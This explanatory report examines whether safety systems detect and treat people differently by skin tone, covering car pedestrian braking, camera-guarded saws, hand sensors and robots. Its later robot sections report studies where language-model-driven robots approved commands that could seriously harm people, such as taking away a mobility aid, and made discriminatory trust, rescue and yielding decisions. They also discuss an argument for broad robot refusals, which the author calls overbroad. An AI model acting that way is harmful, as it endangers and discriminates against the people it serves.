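The daylight results don't rule out an effect of skin tone either. All six cars avoided the crossing and standing mannequins at the top test speed by day, so a small difference could not show up. With low beams, several cars were near the limit of what they could detect, and a slightly weaker signal could turn a stop into a collision. If dark skin does make detection harder, the effect should show most clearly in a low-beam test, but a few runs per car would still miss a moderate gap.

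Better detection with lower beams would help pedestrians of every skin tone, and it would move dark-skinned people further from the point where a small difference affects whether they are detected. The improvement could come from the headlamps, the camera, the software or another sensor, and the standard lets carmakers choose which sensors to use. NHTSA expects most cars to meet the standard with new software and about 5% to need an added radar. Skin tone should not affect radar detection.

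### When brighter clothing makes detection worse

Reflecting more light can make a person harder for some cars to detect. In 2025 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, published night-time tests of three cars using an adult dummy in different clothes. Two of the cars hit the dummy in most runs, and reflective clothing made it harder for them to detect. The third avoided nearly every collision.

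Reflective strips send headlamp light straight back towards the car, so the camera received a strong signal. The problem is probably that bright stripes on a dark figure do not look like the people in the software's training images. Three cars are a small sample, but the third car's success shows that the problem is not inherent in automatic braking.

The result weakens the simplest argument for a skin tone gap, which is that darker skin reflects less light and is therefore harder to detect. Trained software responds to patterns and contrast as well as brightness. A pale face above a black shirt might make a person easier to detect at night, or the software might mistake the face for a separate bright object. Either effect would depend on the car, so nobody can predict the size of the gap, or even its direction, from physics alone.

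The IIHS tests also show that a car that performs well with a standard target can perform poorly when the pedestrian's appearance changes. Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars, likewise uses standard adult and child dummies with moving legs. It has given cars partial credit for slowing down before an impact, so its scores can record differences that a test of whether the car avoids contact would miss. But testing with one standard dummy cannot reveal a gap between skin tones, however detailed the scoring.

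### A deadline that may move to 2031

No carmaker has to meet Standard 127 yet. The current deadline is 1 September 2029 for most manufacturers and a year later for small ones. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving both dates back by two years, to 2031 and 2032. The change is still a proposal, although NHTSA used the word "extends" in its headline. The public has 60 days to comment once the proposal appears in the Federal Register.

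The agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology had not progressed as much as expected. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary and notes that the industry had already received more than five years to comply. When the agency issued the rule, it estimated that the rule would save at least 362 lives a year, counting both pedestrians and people in vehicles.

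The standard also faces a lawsuit that the Alliance for Automotive Innovation filed in January 2025 to have it repealed. The court put the case on hold that February at the government's request and had not ruled by April 2026 (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*).

In its announcement, the agency asks for data on whether the rule is practicable and on the risks of unnecessary braking, but does not mention the mannequin or skin tone. Researchers could still use the comment period to submit the evidence that the agency found lacking in 2024, if they can test production cars with dark and pale mannequins in time.

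IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that all 20 participating manufacturers have now fulfilled a voluntary 2016 commitment to fit automatic braking to nearly all their cars and light trucks. But the commitment concerned low-speed braking to prevent cars from hitting the vehicle ahead, and did not require the systems to detect pedestrians.

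## A saw that stops when its cameras see a hand

German examiners varied skin colour when they tested the Hand Guard, a camera system that drops a saw blade below the table when a hand comes too close. US regulators, by contrast, declined to require automatic braking tests across skin tones. The Hand Guard passed and has been on sale since May 2022, but the examiners do not appear to have published how many hands they tested or how many the system missed. They also ruled that it cannot replace the ordinary blade guard, because nobody can show that its software recognises every hand in every situation.

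### Half a metre in a quarter of a second

The German company Altendorf fits the Hand Guard to a sliding table saw, on which the operator lays a panel on a carriage and pushes it past a circular blade. Germany averages nine reportable accidents per working day on saws of this general type, according to Altendorf's *HAND GUARD* (2026).

Two cameras above the carriage film the area around the blade, and a trained model detects hands in the pictures. IMTEST's *World First* (2022) describes three stages of response. As a hand approaches the blade, lights on the blade guard change from green to red. If it comes closer, the blade slows down, which the operator feels as resistance. Finally, the saw stops the blade and lowers it beneath the table within a quarter of a second. The drop does not damage the machine or the wood, so a false alarm only delays work by the 10 to 20 seconds it takes to get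 the saw ready again.

*Safety device for machine tools* (Schroder, Neufeld and Pohle, 2021), a patent owned by Altendorf, describes software that recognises a hand by its outline, its movement or the way it changes shape. The design can use a colour camera. An outline is easiest to find when the hand and the background differ in brightness, so a dark hand might be harder to detect on walnut and a pale one on birch. The Hand Guard also recognises suitable work gloves, which suggests it does not depend heavily on skin colour.

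The system's certificate covers hands moving at up to 2 metres per second, which Furniture Production, a trade magazine, describes as typical of a slip or a reflex. In a quarter of a second, a hand at that speed covers

distance = 2 m/s × 0.25 s = 0.5 m

The blade often drops faster than that. BG BAU's *Sicherheitsvorrichtungen an Formatkreissägen* (2023), an information sheet from the construction industry's accident insurer, gives a range of 50 to 210 milliseconds (ms). The time probably varies because a blade set high for thick wood has further to fall. The table shows how far a hand moves in these times, at the certified limit and at a slow working speed.

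| Time | Hand at 0.2 m/s | Hand at 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 50 ms (fastest drop) | 1 cm | 10 cm |
| 210 ms (slowest drop) | 4 cm | 42 cm |
| 250 ms (a quarter of a second) | 5 cm | 50 cm |

The cameras therefore have to cover a wide area, which BG BAU gives as about 1.56 by 1.26 metres. If the blade were in the middle, the nearest edge would be 63 cm away, and a hand entering there at 2 metres per second would reach the blade in 315 ms. If lowering the blade took the full quarter of a second, the software would have about 65 ms to recognise the hand, or about two pictures from a camera that takes 30 a second.

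The software has to judge a hand's speed as well as its distance to decide when to drop the blade. Operators often work with their hands less than half a metre from the blade, so a saw that reacted to every hand within that distance would be useless. Judging speed takes at least two pictures in which the software has found the hand. The patent includes one method, which compares the hand's speed with the wood's. A hand pushing a board moves with it, while a slipping hand moves faster.

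Recognising a hand late can be as harmful as missing it. Suppose the model needed three more pictures to recognise a dark hand than a pale one. At 30 pictures a second, a dark hand moving at 2 metres per second would travel another 20 cm before the blade began to drop. No published test shows such a delay, but a test that records only pass or fail could miss one, as with automatic braking.

### What the examiners tested

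European machinery law requires an outside body to examine saws of this kind when no standard covers their design. In 2019, the accident insurer for Germany's wood and metal trades, BGHM, asked the Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (IFA) to evaluate Altendorf's idea. BGHM and IFA wrote requirements for the system, and IFA checked the design on paper and then the finished machine.

IFA (2024) reports that its examiners concentrated on things that might affect hand recognition, varying skin colour, dirt on the skin, tattoos, lighting and the position of the hand. The system passed in May 2022. IFA does not report the number of people or hands tested, the scale it used for skin colour, the pass mark or the results for any group. Furniture Production mentions thousands of tests, but this total also includes tests of the machine's materials and construction.

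Without those numbers, a pass is hard to interpret. Suppose the examiners tried three skin colours, with clean and dirty hands, with and without tattoos, in three kinds of light and five positions. That makes 180 combinations, or 60 for each skin colour. If they tried each combination once and the system never missed, the true miss rate for dark hands could still be as high as about 5%. Showing that it was below 1% would take about 300 tries on dark hands without a miss, and below 0.1% about 3,000. Repeated tries with the same few hands would be even less informative, because a model that recognises a hand once will usually recognise it again.

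The background matters too, and IFA does not list wood colour among the factors it varied. Testing dark hands only on pale wood could miss a problem that appears on dark wood.

BG BAU says that a 15-month trial of 50 machines proved the system effective and reliable, but it gives no figures for misses, false alarms or the operators' skin tones. A trial in ordinary workshops can show that the machines keep running and that false alarms are tolerable. It is much less useful for finding misses, because dangerous slips are rare on any one saw. It would also show little about how well the system works for dark-skinned operators if few of them used those 50 machines.

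Altendorf has also changed the system since the examination. The generation delivered since August 2025 uses an expanded set of training data, which the company says reduces unintended activations. More data can reduce both false alarms and misses, but a change that only made the model less likely to classify something as a hand would increase misses. Altendorf doesn't report miss rates for either generation or mention new tests across skin colours.

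### A check of the operator's own hands

Each time someone starts the saw, the blade will not turn unless the system detects both of the operator's hands. According to IFA, the system can follow more than two hands at once, so it also protects a second worker, but that person should first test by hand whether the cameras detect them too.

This check can catch a skin tone gap that the examiners missed, because an operator whose hands the model cannot recognise at all finds out before the blade moves. The check needs no skin tone categories, and it works equally well when the model misses hands because of scars, missing fingers or dirt. An oximeter can't be checked this way, because the patient can't show it a known oxygen level before relying on the reading.

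The check is much weaker against occasional misses. If the model recognises each hand 90% of the time, independently of the other, an operator passes on the first try 81% of the time. At 50% per hand, the operator passes on the first try a quarter of the time and has about a three-quarters chance of passing within five tries. Someone starting a saw can also hold both hands still and in clear view, while a slipping hand may be blurred, half hidden by the board and visible in only a few pictures.

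If the model never recognises a person, the check prevents them from using the saw. That is far better than an injury, but it could keep a carpenter from working. BG BAU wrote in 2023 that users could not switch the Hand Guard off. The newer generation lets them disable the safety function temporarily for certain tasks, but Altendorf does not say whether someone who fails the start-up check could use this option.

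The system does not learn from the check. IFA states that the model does not learn while the saw is in use, although a British dealer's advertisement in Furniture Production credits the Hand Guard with a "continued learning capability". If the system has trouble detecting someone's hands, the problem will remain unless Altendorf changes the software.

### Why the blade guard stays

IFA classed the Hand Guard as an assistance system, not a protective device. To count as a protective device, it would have to be shown to recognise all hands in every working situation, and IFA considers such proof impossible for a system based on machine learning.

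A light curtain is a simpler safety device that shines a row of light beams in front of a machine. The machine stops if anything blocks a beam. Engineers can work out in advance which objects are large enough to block a beam and what happens if a lamp fails. A trained model, by contrast, has millions of adjustable numbers and no written rule for what a hand is. Testers can count its mistakes on the hands they try, but they cannot deduce from those results how it will respond to a different hand in different light.

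The certificate treats the controls and the hand recognition separately. The controls meet performance level c, a grade in the machine safety standard EN ISO 13849 that allows roughly one to three dangerous failures per million hours. This figure covers faults such as a broken circuit, but not cases where every component works and the model still fails to find the hand in the picture. Furniture Production gives the condition for recognition only as "appropriate hand detection reliability", without a number.

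A second camera doesn't solve the problem either. Kampf's *Milestone in occupational safety*, an account from a sister company of Altendorf's safety consultants, describes one of the two cameras as redundant, meaning the other can take over if it fails. Suppose the model misses 5% of hands in the pictures from each camera. If the misses were independent, it would miss the same hand in both cameras' pictures only 0.25% of the time. But if the model has trouble with a person's skin tone, it will probably make the same mistake with both cameras, and the combined miss rate will stay close to 5%.

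Schroder and colleagues include a cleverer safeguard in their patent. If the board is moving and the software can't find a hand, the saw treats the situation as dangerous, since somebody is presumably pushing the board. The saw would then stop if the software completely failed to recognise an operator's hands, but not if it found one hand and missed the other. The patent claim also doesn't show that Altendorf built the feature into the product.

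IFA's ruling did not keep the Hand Guard off the market, though one could object that the standard is unreasonably strict because no sensor works in every possible situation. The main consequence of the ruling is that the saw must keep its ordinary blade guard, a hood that covers the part of the blade above the wood and works the same way for everyone. The saw would need the hood anyway to contain chips and dust.

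The hood is not always a reliable backup. IFA notes that operators often adjust it wrongly and that serious hand injuries happen despite it. If the cameras miss a hand while the hood is too high, the operator has no other protection. Operators who trust the cameras may also take less care with the hood, although nobody seems to have studied this.

### Recognising skin by its water

Other researchers have tried to detect hands in ways that skin tone should hardly affect. A group at Bonn-Rhein-Sieg University of Applied Sciences has spent years developing sensors that recognise the material of skin instead of the shape of a hand. The sensors rely on skin of every colour reflecting about the same amount of light at wavelengths above 1.2 micrometres, where water accounts for most of the absorption.

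The sensor that Schwaneberg, Steiner and Jung (2012), in *Lernfähiges, berührungsloses Infrarot-Sensorsystem für Schutzeinrichtungen an Sägen*, describe sends out short flashes at 830, 1,060, 1,300 and 1,550 nm and measures how much of each comes back. It compares the wavelengths with one another, so that distance and angle matter less. A later camera from the same group uses a normalised difference, where A and B are the brightness at two wavelengths:

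difference = (A − B) ÷ (A + B)

Suppose, using invented but realistic numbers, that a pale hand reflects 55% of the light at 1,060 nm and 10% at 1,550 nm. The difference divided by the sum is 0.69. A darker hand that reflects 50% and 10% gives 0.67, while dry wood that reflects 60% and 45% gives 0.14. If the pale hand moves away until both signals fall to a quarter, its result is still 0.69. A threshold of 0.5 would separate either hand from the dry wood. Wet wood is harder to distinguish from a hand, because the water in it also absorbs strongly at 1,550 nm.

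Schwaneberg and colleagues chose the wavelengths by measuring the skin of 329 people, 76 pieces of wood, 20 samples of meat and 40 gloves. In the laboratory, they could use the sensor's data to tell skin from every typical workpiece, including wet wood, without error. But the laboratory's safety rules did not allow them to switch on the construction saw they used for testing, so they simulated the sawing. The sensor also worked best from 10 cm upwards, while a saw of this kind needs one that works between 2.5 and 10 cm.

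Gloves and dirt interfere with detection more than pigment does. The nitrile gloves common on building sites produce sensor readings much like those from coated wood or other plastics, and heavy dirt can hide the skin altogether. The group's solution, similar to Altendorf's start-up check, is a skin sensor in the saw's start button, so someone wearing a glove that the system can't recognise cannot start the machine. Schwaneberg and colleagues acknowledge that the button does not rule out heavily soiled hands and that operators would need training.

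A point sensor is very fast. *Material classification through distance aware multispectral data fusion* (Schwaneberg, Köckemann and colleagues, 2013) describes signal processing designed to guarantee a reaction time of under 2 ms. A hand moving at 2 metres per second travels less than 4 mm in that time. But the sensor monitors only one spot, and the blade still takes time to stop or drop.

A camera covers a larger area but is slower. The camera in *Design of an Active Multispectral SWIR Camera System for Skin Detection* (Steiner, Sporrer and colleagues, 2016) needed 50 ms to take one full set of pictures. A fast hand can move 10 cm in that time, so it appears in a different place in each picture. Correcting for this on the team's computer reduced the rate to about 6.5 sets a second, so a hand could move about 31 cm between sets. Newer computers should be faster.

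Steiner and colleagues reported that their trained classifier correctly sorted all 77,771 skin pixels and all 101,334 pixels of other materials. After they added masks made to imitate skin, it missed 87 of 146,821 skin pixels, or 0.06%. A hand covers thousands of pixels, so missing a few matters little.

These figures are weaker evidence about people than they appear. The researchers split the data by pixel, so pixels from one person could be in both the training and test sets, which makes the test easier than testing on new people. They also photographed faces, not hands. Of the 135 participants, only three had Fitzpatrick type V skin and one had type VI. The physics of water absorption is a better reason than this sample to expect similar results on dark skin.

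*Safe Person Recognition at Industrial Robots with an Active NIR Camera System*, from DGUV, Germany's umbrella organisation for accident insurers, summarises a related project completed in 2016. The camera missed about 26 in every million skin pixels. Its recognition rate for all pixels belonging to people was lower, at 98.1%, because clothes are harder to classify than skin. It took 25 sets of pictures a second, and fast movement was again a limit. The summary does not include results by skin type.

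### Electric fields and coloured gloves

Capacitive saws sense a hand electrically, so skin colour should not matter. The best known is SawStop. When skin touches the blade, an electrical signal fires a cartridge that stops the blade. According to Schreinerzeitung (2020), this mechanism is unsuitable for large sliding table saws because their moving parts are heavier.

The Austrian company Felder makes a capacitive system for such saws. According to BG BAU, the system uses the blade itself as the sensor, reacts when a hand is a few millimetres away and lowers the blade within a few milliseconds. Metal and other conductive materials can cause false alarms, so the operator can switch the system off with a key, and a red light flashes as a warning while it is off.

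The short range limits the saw's time to react. A hand detected 5 mm from the blade reaches it in 25 ms when moving at 0.2 metres per second, but in only 2.5 ms at 2 metres per second. The faster hand may touch the blade before it has dropped.

Altendorf's *Fraunhofer IPA study on two current safety assistance systems* (2023) reports a German research institute's comparison of a camera system and a capacitive one. At speeds from 0.2 to 2 metres per second, both detected the test pieces and lowered the blade, but only the camera system avoided damage in every test. Altendorf sells the camera system and does not give the number of runs. The test pieces were not human hands, so the comparison does not show how either system performs on different skin tones. A capacitive saw that leaves a small cut on anyone might be safer for a dark-skinned operator than a camera saw that prevents every cut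 on the hands it recognises but misses some hands altogether. Nobody has published the miss rates needed to choose between them.

Capacitive sensors that don't use the blade could detect a hand from farther away. *Electronic Safety System for Table Saw* (Cavedo, Esmaili and Norgia, 2023) describes a system with two electrodes in front of the blade that measures the electrical coupling between them at several frequencies. A nearby hand weakens the coupling, while wood, even when wet, does not have the same effect at every frequency. An earlier IFA project, DGUV's *Non-contact protective device for finger detection on circular saws*, recommended combining an electric field with a body heat sensor. Neither depends on skin colour, and the researchers expected the materials to cost less than €250 per saw in mass production.

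Detecting a hand is harder on butchers' band saws, because the sensor has to distinguish a living hand from meat. Schwaneberg and colleagues found so little contrast between the two in the near infrared that they expected errors in practice. DGUV's *Contactless detection of human skin by means of tissue oxygen saturation* describes an attempt to use the oxygen in living tissue instead. This could bring back the skin tone problem that oximeters have and that the longer wavelengths avoid.

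Some meat saws use a simpler method. Their operators must wear coloured gloves, and a camera stops the saw when a glove comes too close to the blade (DGUV, 2020). The maker chooses a colour that stands out from meat, bone and steel, so the operator's skin tone no longer matters. But a bare hand may not stop the blade, so the saw must also prevent anyone from starting it without the gloves.

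## Robots that grasp, hand over objects and choose between people

A robot that takes a tool from someone has to close its gripper a few centimetres from their fingers, whereas a saw with cameras only has to detect a hand and move the blade away. The robot might locate dark hands less accurately, or it might locate everyone's hands equally well but still serve some people later or less often because of their skin tone. Software that outlines skin in photographs does worse on the darkest skin, but nobody appears to have published a handover trial with results by skin tone. There is more evidence of unequal treatment, but it comes from simulations and from questioning language models, and most of it compares people by race instead of skin tone.

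### From an outstretched hand to a closed gripper

When a person hands a screwdriver to a camera-guided robot arm, the robot usually has to find the hand, tell it apart from the screwdriver, plan a grasp that avoids the fingers, and take the tool as the person lets go.

A colour camera films the scene and a depth camera measures the distance to each point in it. *Humanoid Factors* (Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues, 2026), a design framework for human-shaped robots, calls for high-resolution depth at 0.3 to 1 metre for precise handling. A trained model labels each pixel as hand, object or background, a step called segmentation. Combining the labels with the distances gives the robot one set of three-dimensional points for the hand and another for the object. Planning software proposes many positions for the gripper and rejects any that come too close to a hand point.

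Many depth cameras use near-infrared light, so skin tone should affect the distances they measure less than it affects the colour image. But depth alone can't easily show the boundary between a thumb and the handle it is touching, so the robot has to find it largely from colour and shape.

A robot that misjudges the boundary between a hand and the object it holds can pinch someone. Suppose the planner keeps the gripper's jaws at least 15 mm from the nearest detected point on the hand, and the segmentation misses the last 20 mm of a fingertip lying along a screwdriver's handle. The planner treats the missed part as screwdriver, so it can place a jaw over the last 5 mm of the fingertip. A 30 mm margin would keep the jaw 10 mm clear of it. But if only 40 mm of the handle sticks out of the hand, the wider margin leaves the robot 10 mm to grip instead of 25, and it may drop the tool or abort the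 grasp.

The opposite error also leads to drops. If the model labels part of the handle as hand, the planner has less of the tool to hold and may choose a weak grip near the end. Software that relies on colour could mislabel a brown wooden handle this way, whoever is holding it.

When a robot gives an object to a person, it has to let go at the right time. If it releases a cup as soon as the camera detects fingers around it, a false detection makes the robot drop the cup, and a missed detection leaves the person tugging at it. A force sensor in the robot's wrist avoids both problems by detecting the person's pull, which doesn't depend on skin tone. Taking an object from a person is harder to make safe, because the gripper has to start closing before a force sensor can detect contact. Limiting the gripper's force makes a pinch less serious, but also limits the weight it can hold.

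### Outlining light and dark skin

Xu, Sarkar and Abbott (2022), in *Color Invariant Skin Segmentation*, tested several ways of outlining skin on 2,000 photographs in which people had marked the skin pixels by hand. The photographs show faces and bodies as well as hands, and Xu and colleagues sorted them by Fitzpatrick type. They scored each method with a measure called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

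Precision is the share of pixels labelled as skin that really are skin. Recall is the share of real skin pixels that the software finds, so a recall of 90% means a miss rate of 10%. The table shows the scores as percentages.

| Method | Type I (lightest) | Types II–V | Type VI (darkest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed colour rules, first version | 67.6 | 67.6–70.4 | 46.9 |
| Fixed colour rules, second version | 66.1 | 70.5–72.0 | 56.5 |
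| Colour probabilities learned from examples | 64.7 | 73.3–75.9 | 46.8 |
| FCN, a neural network | 89.0 | 89.6–90.0 | 83.4 |
| FCN with recoloured training pictures | 90.1 | 89.9–90.3 | 83.0 |
| U-Net, another neural network | 87.2 | 89.6–92.0 | 84.7 |
| U-Net with recoloured training pictures | 90.9 | 89.4–91.3 | 86.1 |

The three older methods classify each pixel by its colour, and all of them did much worse on the darkest skin. The neural networks also use texture and surroundings. They did far better on every skin type and had a much smaller gap between skin types, but they still scored lowest on type VI.

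Scores did not fall steadily as skin got darker. The ordinary U-Net scored best on type V and worst on type VI, and it scored lower on type I than on types II to V. The collection contains few pictures of very dark skin, which makes the type VI scores less certain than the others. The shortage of training examples probably also explains part of the drop on type VI.

Xu and colleagues tried to make the networks rely less on colour by adding copies of the training pictures with altered hue, saturation and brightness, which increased the set from 1,600 pictures to 30,400. This raised U-Net's score on type VI by 1.3 points but lowered its score on type V by 2.6. It did not improve FCN's score on type VI. They describe the networks as performing almost uniformly across skin tones, which is too generous because a gap of at least three points remained between type VI and every other type.

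The F1 score also does not distinguish missed skin from objects mislabeled as skin, the difference that matters most in a handover. A score of 86% could mean a recall of 80% and a precision of 93%, or the reverse. At 80% recall, the robot misses a fifth of the hand and might close its gripper there. At 80% precision, it finds nearly all of the hand but also labels parts of other objects as skin, so it is more likely to avoid a safe grasp than to pinch someone.

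The location of the missing pixels also matters. An adult hand's outline covers roughly 150 square centimetres, and one finger about 15. A recall of 90% could therefore mean the software missed a thin strip around the hand, which a 15 mm safety margin would cover, or an entire finger, which it would not. A useful test for robots would measure the largest distance between the true edge of the hand and the edge the software found.

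### Hand tracking and who took part in the tests

Other systems track a hand by estimating the positions of its joints. Virtual reality headsets do this so that people can use their hands instead of a controller, and similar software can let someone steer a robot by gesture. In *Hand tracking for immersive virtual reality*, Buckingham (2021) wrote that the field had not explicitly considered skin pigmentation. His evidence for a possible problem was anecdotal and came from other devices, such as soap dispensers and heart-rate monitors.

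Buckingham thought a skin tone gap in hand tracking could come from either the cameras or the training data. Some trackers emit their own infrared light, which should help the cameras but would not make up for having too few dark-skinned hands to train on. He suggested letting people record their own hands to train the tracker, as some speech systems do with voices. This would also help people with missing fingers or unusual joints, but a robot in a shop or hospital would have to track the hands of many people who had never recorded them.

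Studies of headsets have included few people with dark skin. *Accuracy Evaluation of Touch Tasks in Commodity Virtual and Augmented Reality* (2021) measured how accurately headsets located the fingertips of 20 people. It notes that skin type might influence tracking, but all of its participants had Fitzpatrick types I to IV. In *Hafnia Hands* (2021), 112 participants guided virtual hands through a series of moving boxes, and ten of them reported type V or VI. The study was about the appearance of virtual hands. Ten people would have been too few to rule out a serious tracking problem, because even if tracking had worked for all of them, the failure rate among people with dark skin could have been as high as about 26%.

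*Dorsal Hand Images for Immersive (XR) and Privacy-preserving Age Assurance* (2026) describes a newer, much more varied collection of hand photographs, made for software that estimates a person's age. It includes the backs and palms of both hands. Of the 428 people with usable skin tone measurements, 40.4% had dark skin, 36.0% medium and 23.6% light.

Those shares are approximate because the researchers calculated the individual typology angle (ITA) from photographs taken in uncontrolled light. For example, skin with a lightness of 60 and a yellowness of 15 has an ITA of 34°. If the photograph is too dark and records a lightness of 45, the ITA falls to −18°, and medium skin appears much darker than it is. The researchers reduced this risk by using the best-lit part of the hand, and they describe the figures as a rough guide to diversity.

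Developers could use a collection like this to check a robot's hand detector, although it shows people posing their hands for a camera instead of gripping tools. It is unclear how many dark-skinned hands appear in the pictures used to train handover robots.

Nobody can work out a rate of pinches or drops from the segmentation scores without a handover trial. A robot with accurate depth sensing, wide safety margins and a weak gripper might avoid both even with a poor outline of the hand, while one that works quickly with small objects might not. A skin tone gap in handovers is plausible for robots that rely on colour to find skin, but the evidence is too limited to say whether one exists for robots with modern hand detectors.

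### Blocks with faces on them

A robot can also detect two people equally well but treat them differently. *Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes* (Hundt, Agnew and colleagues, 2022) tested this with a simulated robot arm. The arm ran CLIPort, a published system that uses a typed command and an overhead picture of a table to select what to pick up and where to put it. CLIPort relies on CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match pictures with captions from the internet.

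Each trial began with two blocks on a table. Each block had one passport-style photograph repeated on every side, and the two people pictured differed in race, gender or both. The photographs came from a research collection of 597 people who had chosen their own race and sex from a short list. Each command followed a template, as in "pack the doctor block in the brown box", and the robot arm could make up to three moves. Hundt and colleagues ran about 1.3 million trials with 62 commands, using terms for jobs, religions and racial groups, insults, and words such as "good" and "criminal".

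The table shows how often a block ended up in the box, averaged over all the commands.

| Person pictured | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| White | 44.5% | 49.0% |
| Asian | 43.5% | 49.1% |
| Latina or Latino | 40.8% | 48.6% |
| Black | 37.5% | 46.5% |

In every racial group, the arm packed blocks showing women less often than blocks showing men, and it packed blocks showing Black women least often. Race made much less difference among men. Asian and White men had almost the same rate, and the rate for Black men was about 2.5 points lower.

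These averages are hard to interpret as harm because the commands mix good and bad labels, such as "doctor" and "murderer", and being packed less often is a disadvantage only for the good ones. Hundt and colleagues therefore also compared each command with the neutral "pack the person block". The arm chose Black men about 10% more often with "criminal" than with "person", and it chose women of every group less often with "doctor" than with "person". The researchers also report that it chose Latino men about 10% more often with "janitor", but their chart marks no statistically significant change for Latino men for any command it includes.

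The number of trials makes the results look more certain than they are. Each photograph appeared more than 4,000 times on average, so the trials repeat the same faces in new positions. With so many trials, tiny gaps become statistically significant, and Hundt and colleagues counted any significant gap as a malignant stereotype, including one of about half a point between Latino and Asian men. The large gap between men and women does not depend on this definition, but some of the smaller gaps might change with a different set of photographs.

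The experiment also provides little evidence about skin tone because it sorted people by race. The arm could have been responding to hair, facial features or how well a face stood out from the background colour. The people were flat pictures on cubes, and the simulated gripper could pick up any object perfectly. Hundt and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one of several robot systems built on CLIP, and that their categories came from the US and left out many people.

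They argue that the arm should have refused most of the commands. A photograph contains no evidence that someone is a criminal or a doctor, so any choice has to come from a stereotype. Commands to pick out a "good" person have the same problem, because choosing one person means rejecting another without a reason. They propose that the robot stop and explain why the command is inappropriate.

The arm put neither block in the box in 33% of trials, which Hundt and colleagues count as successful refusals. They point out that a robot with its emergency stop pressed would score 100% on this measure. But CLIPort has no evident way to recognise an improper request, so many of these trials were probably failures to find a match. The placement rates imply that the arm packed exactly one block in roughly 44% of trials and both in 23%, so it made a clear choice between the two people in less than half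 of the trials.

Their rule for refusals is also too broad in places. It requires a robot to refuse "pack the person block", although both photographs show a person. Packing both blocks would be a reasonable response, and packing one group's blocks less often would then be a failure of recognition. A robot could also properly take medicine to "the doctor" if it read a name badge or asked. The objection applies to judging people from their faces. A robot that refused every command mentioning a kind of person would be of little use in a hospital.

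The harm would depend on the robot's job. Hundt and colleagues give the example of a toy robot that keeps choosing the same kind of doll when it hands a child the "doctor" doll. They also suggest that a warehouse could charge more to handle packages whose pictures its robots fail to recognise. The experiment shows that a biased model can change a robot's movements, but not that anyone would be injured, because nothing in it touched a person.

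### Robots run by language models

Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) later used words instead of pictures in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*. Some robots use a language model to choose their next action. The developer describes the situation and the robot's possible actions in text, the model gives each action a probability, and the robot carries out the most likely one it can perform.

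Azeem and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, a small model that can run on a robot's own computer. In one prompt, they described a robot that could stand close to a person, at a moderate distance or far away. In others, they asked how far to trust a co-worker, how urgently to rescue someone and what security risk a person posed. They changed only the description of the person, for example from "a German person" to "a Black person". When a task required choosing between two people, they ran each prompt with the people in both orders and averaged the results, because a model might choose the first person more often.

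Mistral's average probability of a harmful response was highest for Black people. "Black" was the only description for which it put the probability of a dirty office above 50%, and it also rated Black people as untrustworthy co-workers and high security risks. GPT-3.5 produced almost none of these responses for Black people. Its harmful responses were mostly about disabled people, such as low trust ratings for blind or paralysed people.

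The direction of the bias also changed with the task. Both models tended to give low rescue priority to White and able-bodied people. This might reflect the greater danger other groups face in disasters, but that danger would be a poor reason to leave an injured White person waiting.

Small changes in wording could matter as much as who the person was. GPT-3.5 predicted a dirty room for a "Gypsy" but not for a "Romani" person, although both words refer to the same people, many of whom consider "Gypsy" a slur. It also predicted a dirty room for a White man with ADHD but not for a Black man with ADHD. Such inconsistent results are a good reason not to let a model make these decisions, but they also make it hard to predict which group a particular robot would treat worse.

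The study assumes that the robot has a description of the person's identity, which might come from a conversation, a user profile or a camera system that guesses it. A robot without this information could not discriminate in the way the study tested. The prompts contained racial and ethnic terms, including "Brown", but no measured skin tones.

Azeem and colleagues separately tested whether models would approve dangerous instructions, such as taking away someone's mobility aid. King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* reports that every model approved at least one command that could cause serious harm. The researchers want independent safety certification like that in aviation and medicine. Such failures endanger people of every skin tone and may be the more urgent problem.

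Some newer work uses pictures and maps as well as text. *Fairness risk and its privacy-enabled solution in AI-driven robotic applications* (2026) describes a robot that had to deliver documents to one of several human resources staff. Three OpenAI models chose its route from a map, with 100 runs either in total or per model, and they consistently sent it to the same person, which gave her extra work. The paper suggests that her age, gender and cultural background made her seem more experienced. The experiment did not examine skin tone. The models may also have chosen her because of her position on the map or in the list, so it is important to average over both orders, as Azeem and colleagues did.

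### Stopping for a pedestrian

Deciding whether to stop a car for someone carries a more direct risk of bodily harm. Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, tested whether general-purpose models would stop a car for different pedestrians. They cite a US study in which Black pedestrians waited 32% longer than White ones for human drivers to let them cross. They are concerned that a model trained on human writing and pictures could learn the same habit.

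For the text test, the researchers chose street images in which a pedestrian was about to cross and had a model describe each one. They removed any mention of gender and any wording that made the need to stop obvious, which left 3,157 descriptions. They then added one trait at a time, such as "very dark brown" skin, and asked four language models whether the car should stop. Because the rest of the description stayed the same, any change in the answer had to come from the added words.

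The answer from three of the models, including GPT-4o, was nearly always that the car should stop. The fourth, Qwen-3, typically gave that answer about 70% of the time, and its answers varied with every trait in the test, including skin tone. Traits other than skin tone had the largest effects. Qwen-3's answer was to stop for 61% of pedestrians described as female and 92% of those with no stated gender, but for only 10% of those described as paralysed.

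One possible fix is to remove identity traits such as gender before the model decides. The model that wrote the descriptions mentioned gender without being asked in about 8% of the selected scenes, so this information could easily enter a real system. Models tended to stop more often when they lacked information about identity, but Mistral stopped slightly less often when the description left out gender.

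The image test is harder to interpret because Yoldas and colleagues could not show the same street with only the pedestrian's skin changed, so they relied on the models' own outputs. They asked each model whether the pedestrian meant to cross and whether the car needed to stop to make that safe. If the answer was yes, they asked whether the car should stop, and separately prompted the model to estimate traits such as skin tone. The table shows how often four image-language models then output a decision to stop.

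| Model | Typical stop rate | One difference between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-VL | 8% | "Fair white" skin 7%, dark skin 0% |
| Qwen-3-VL | 30% | Women 35%, men 28% |
| SPHINX | 15% | "Black" 20%, "White" 10% |
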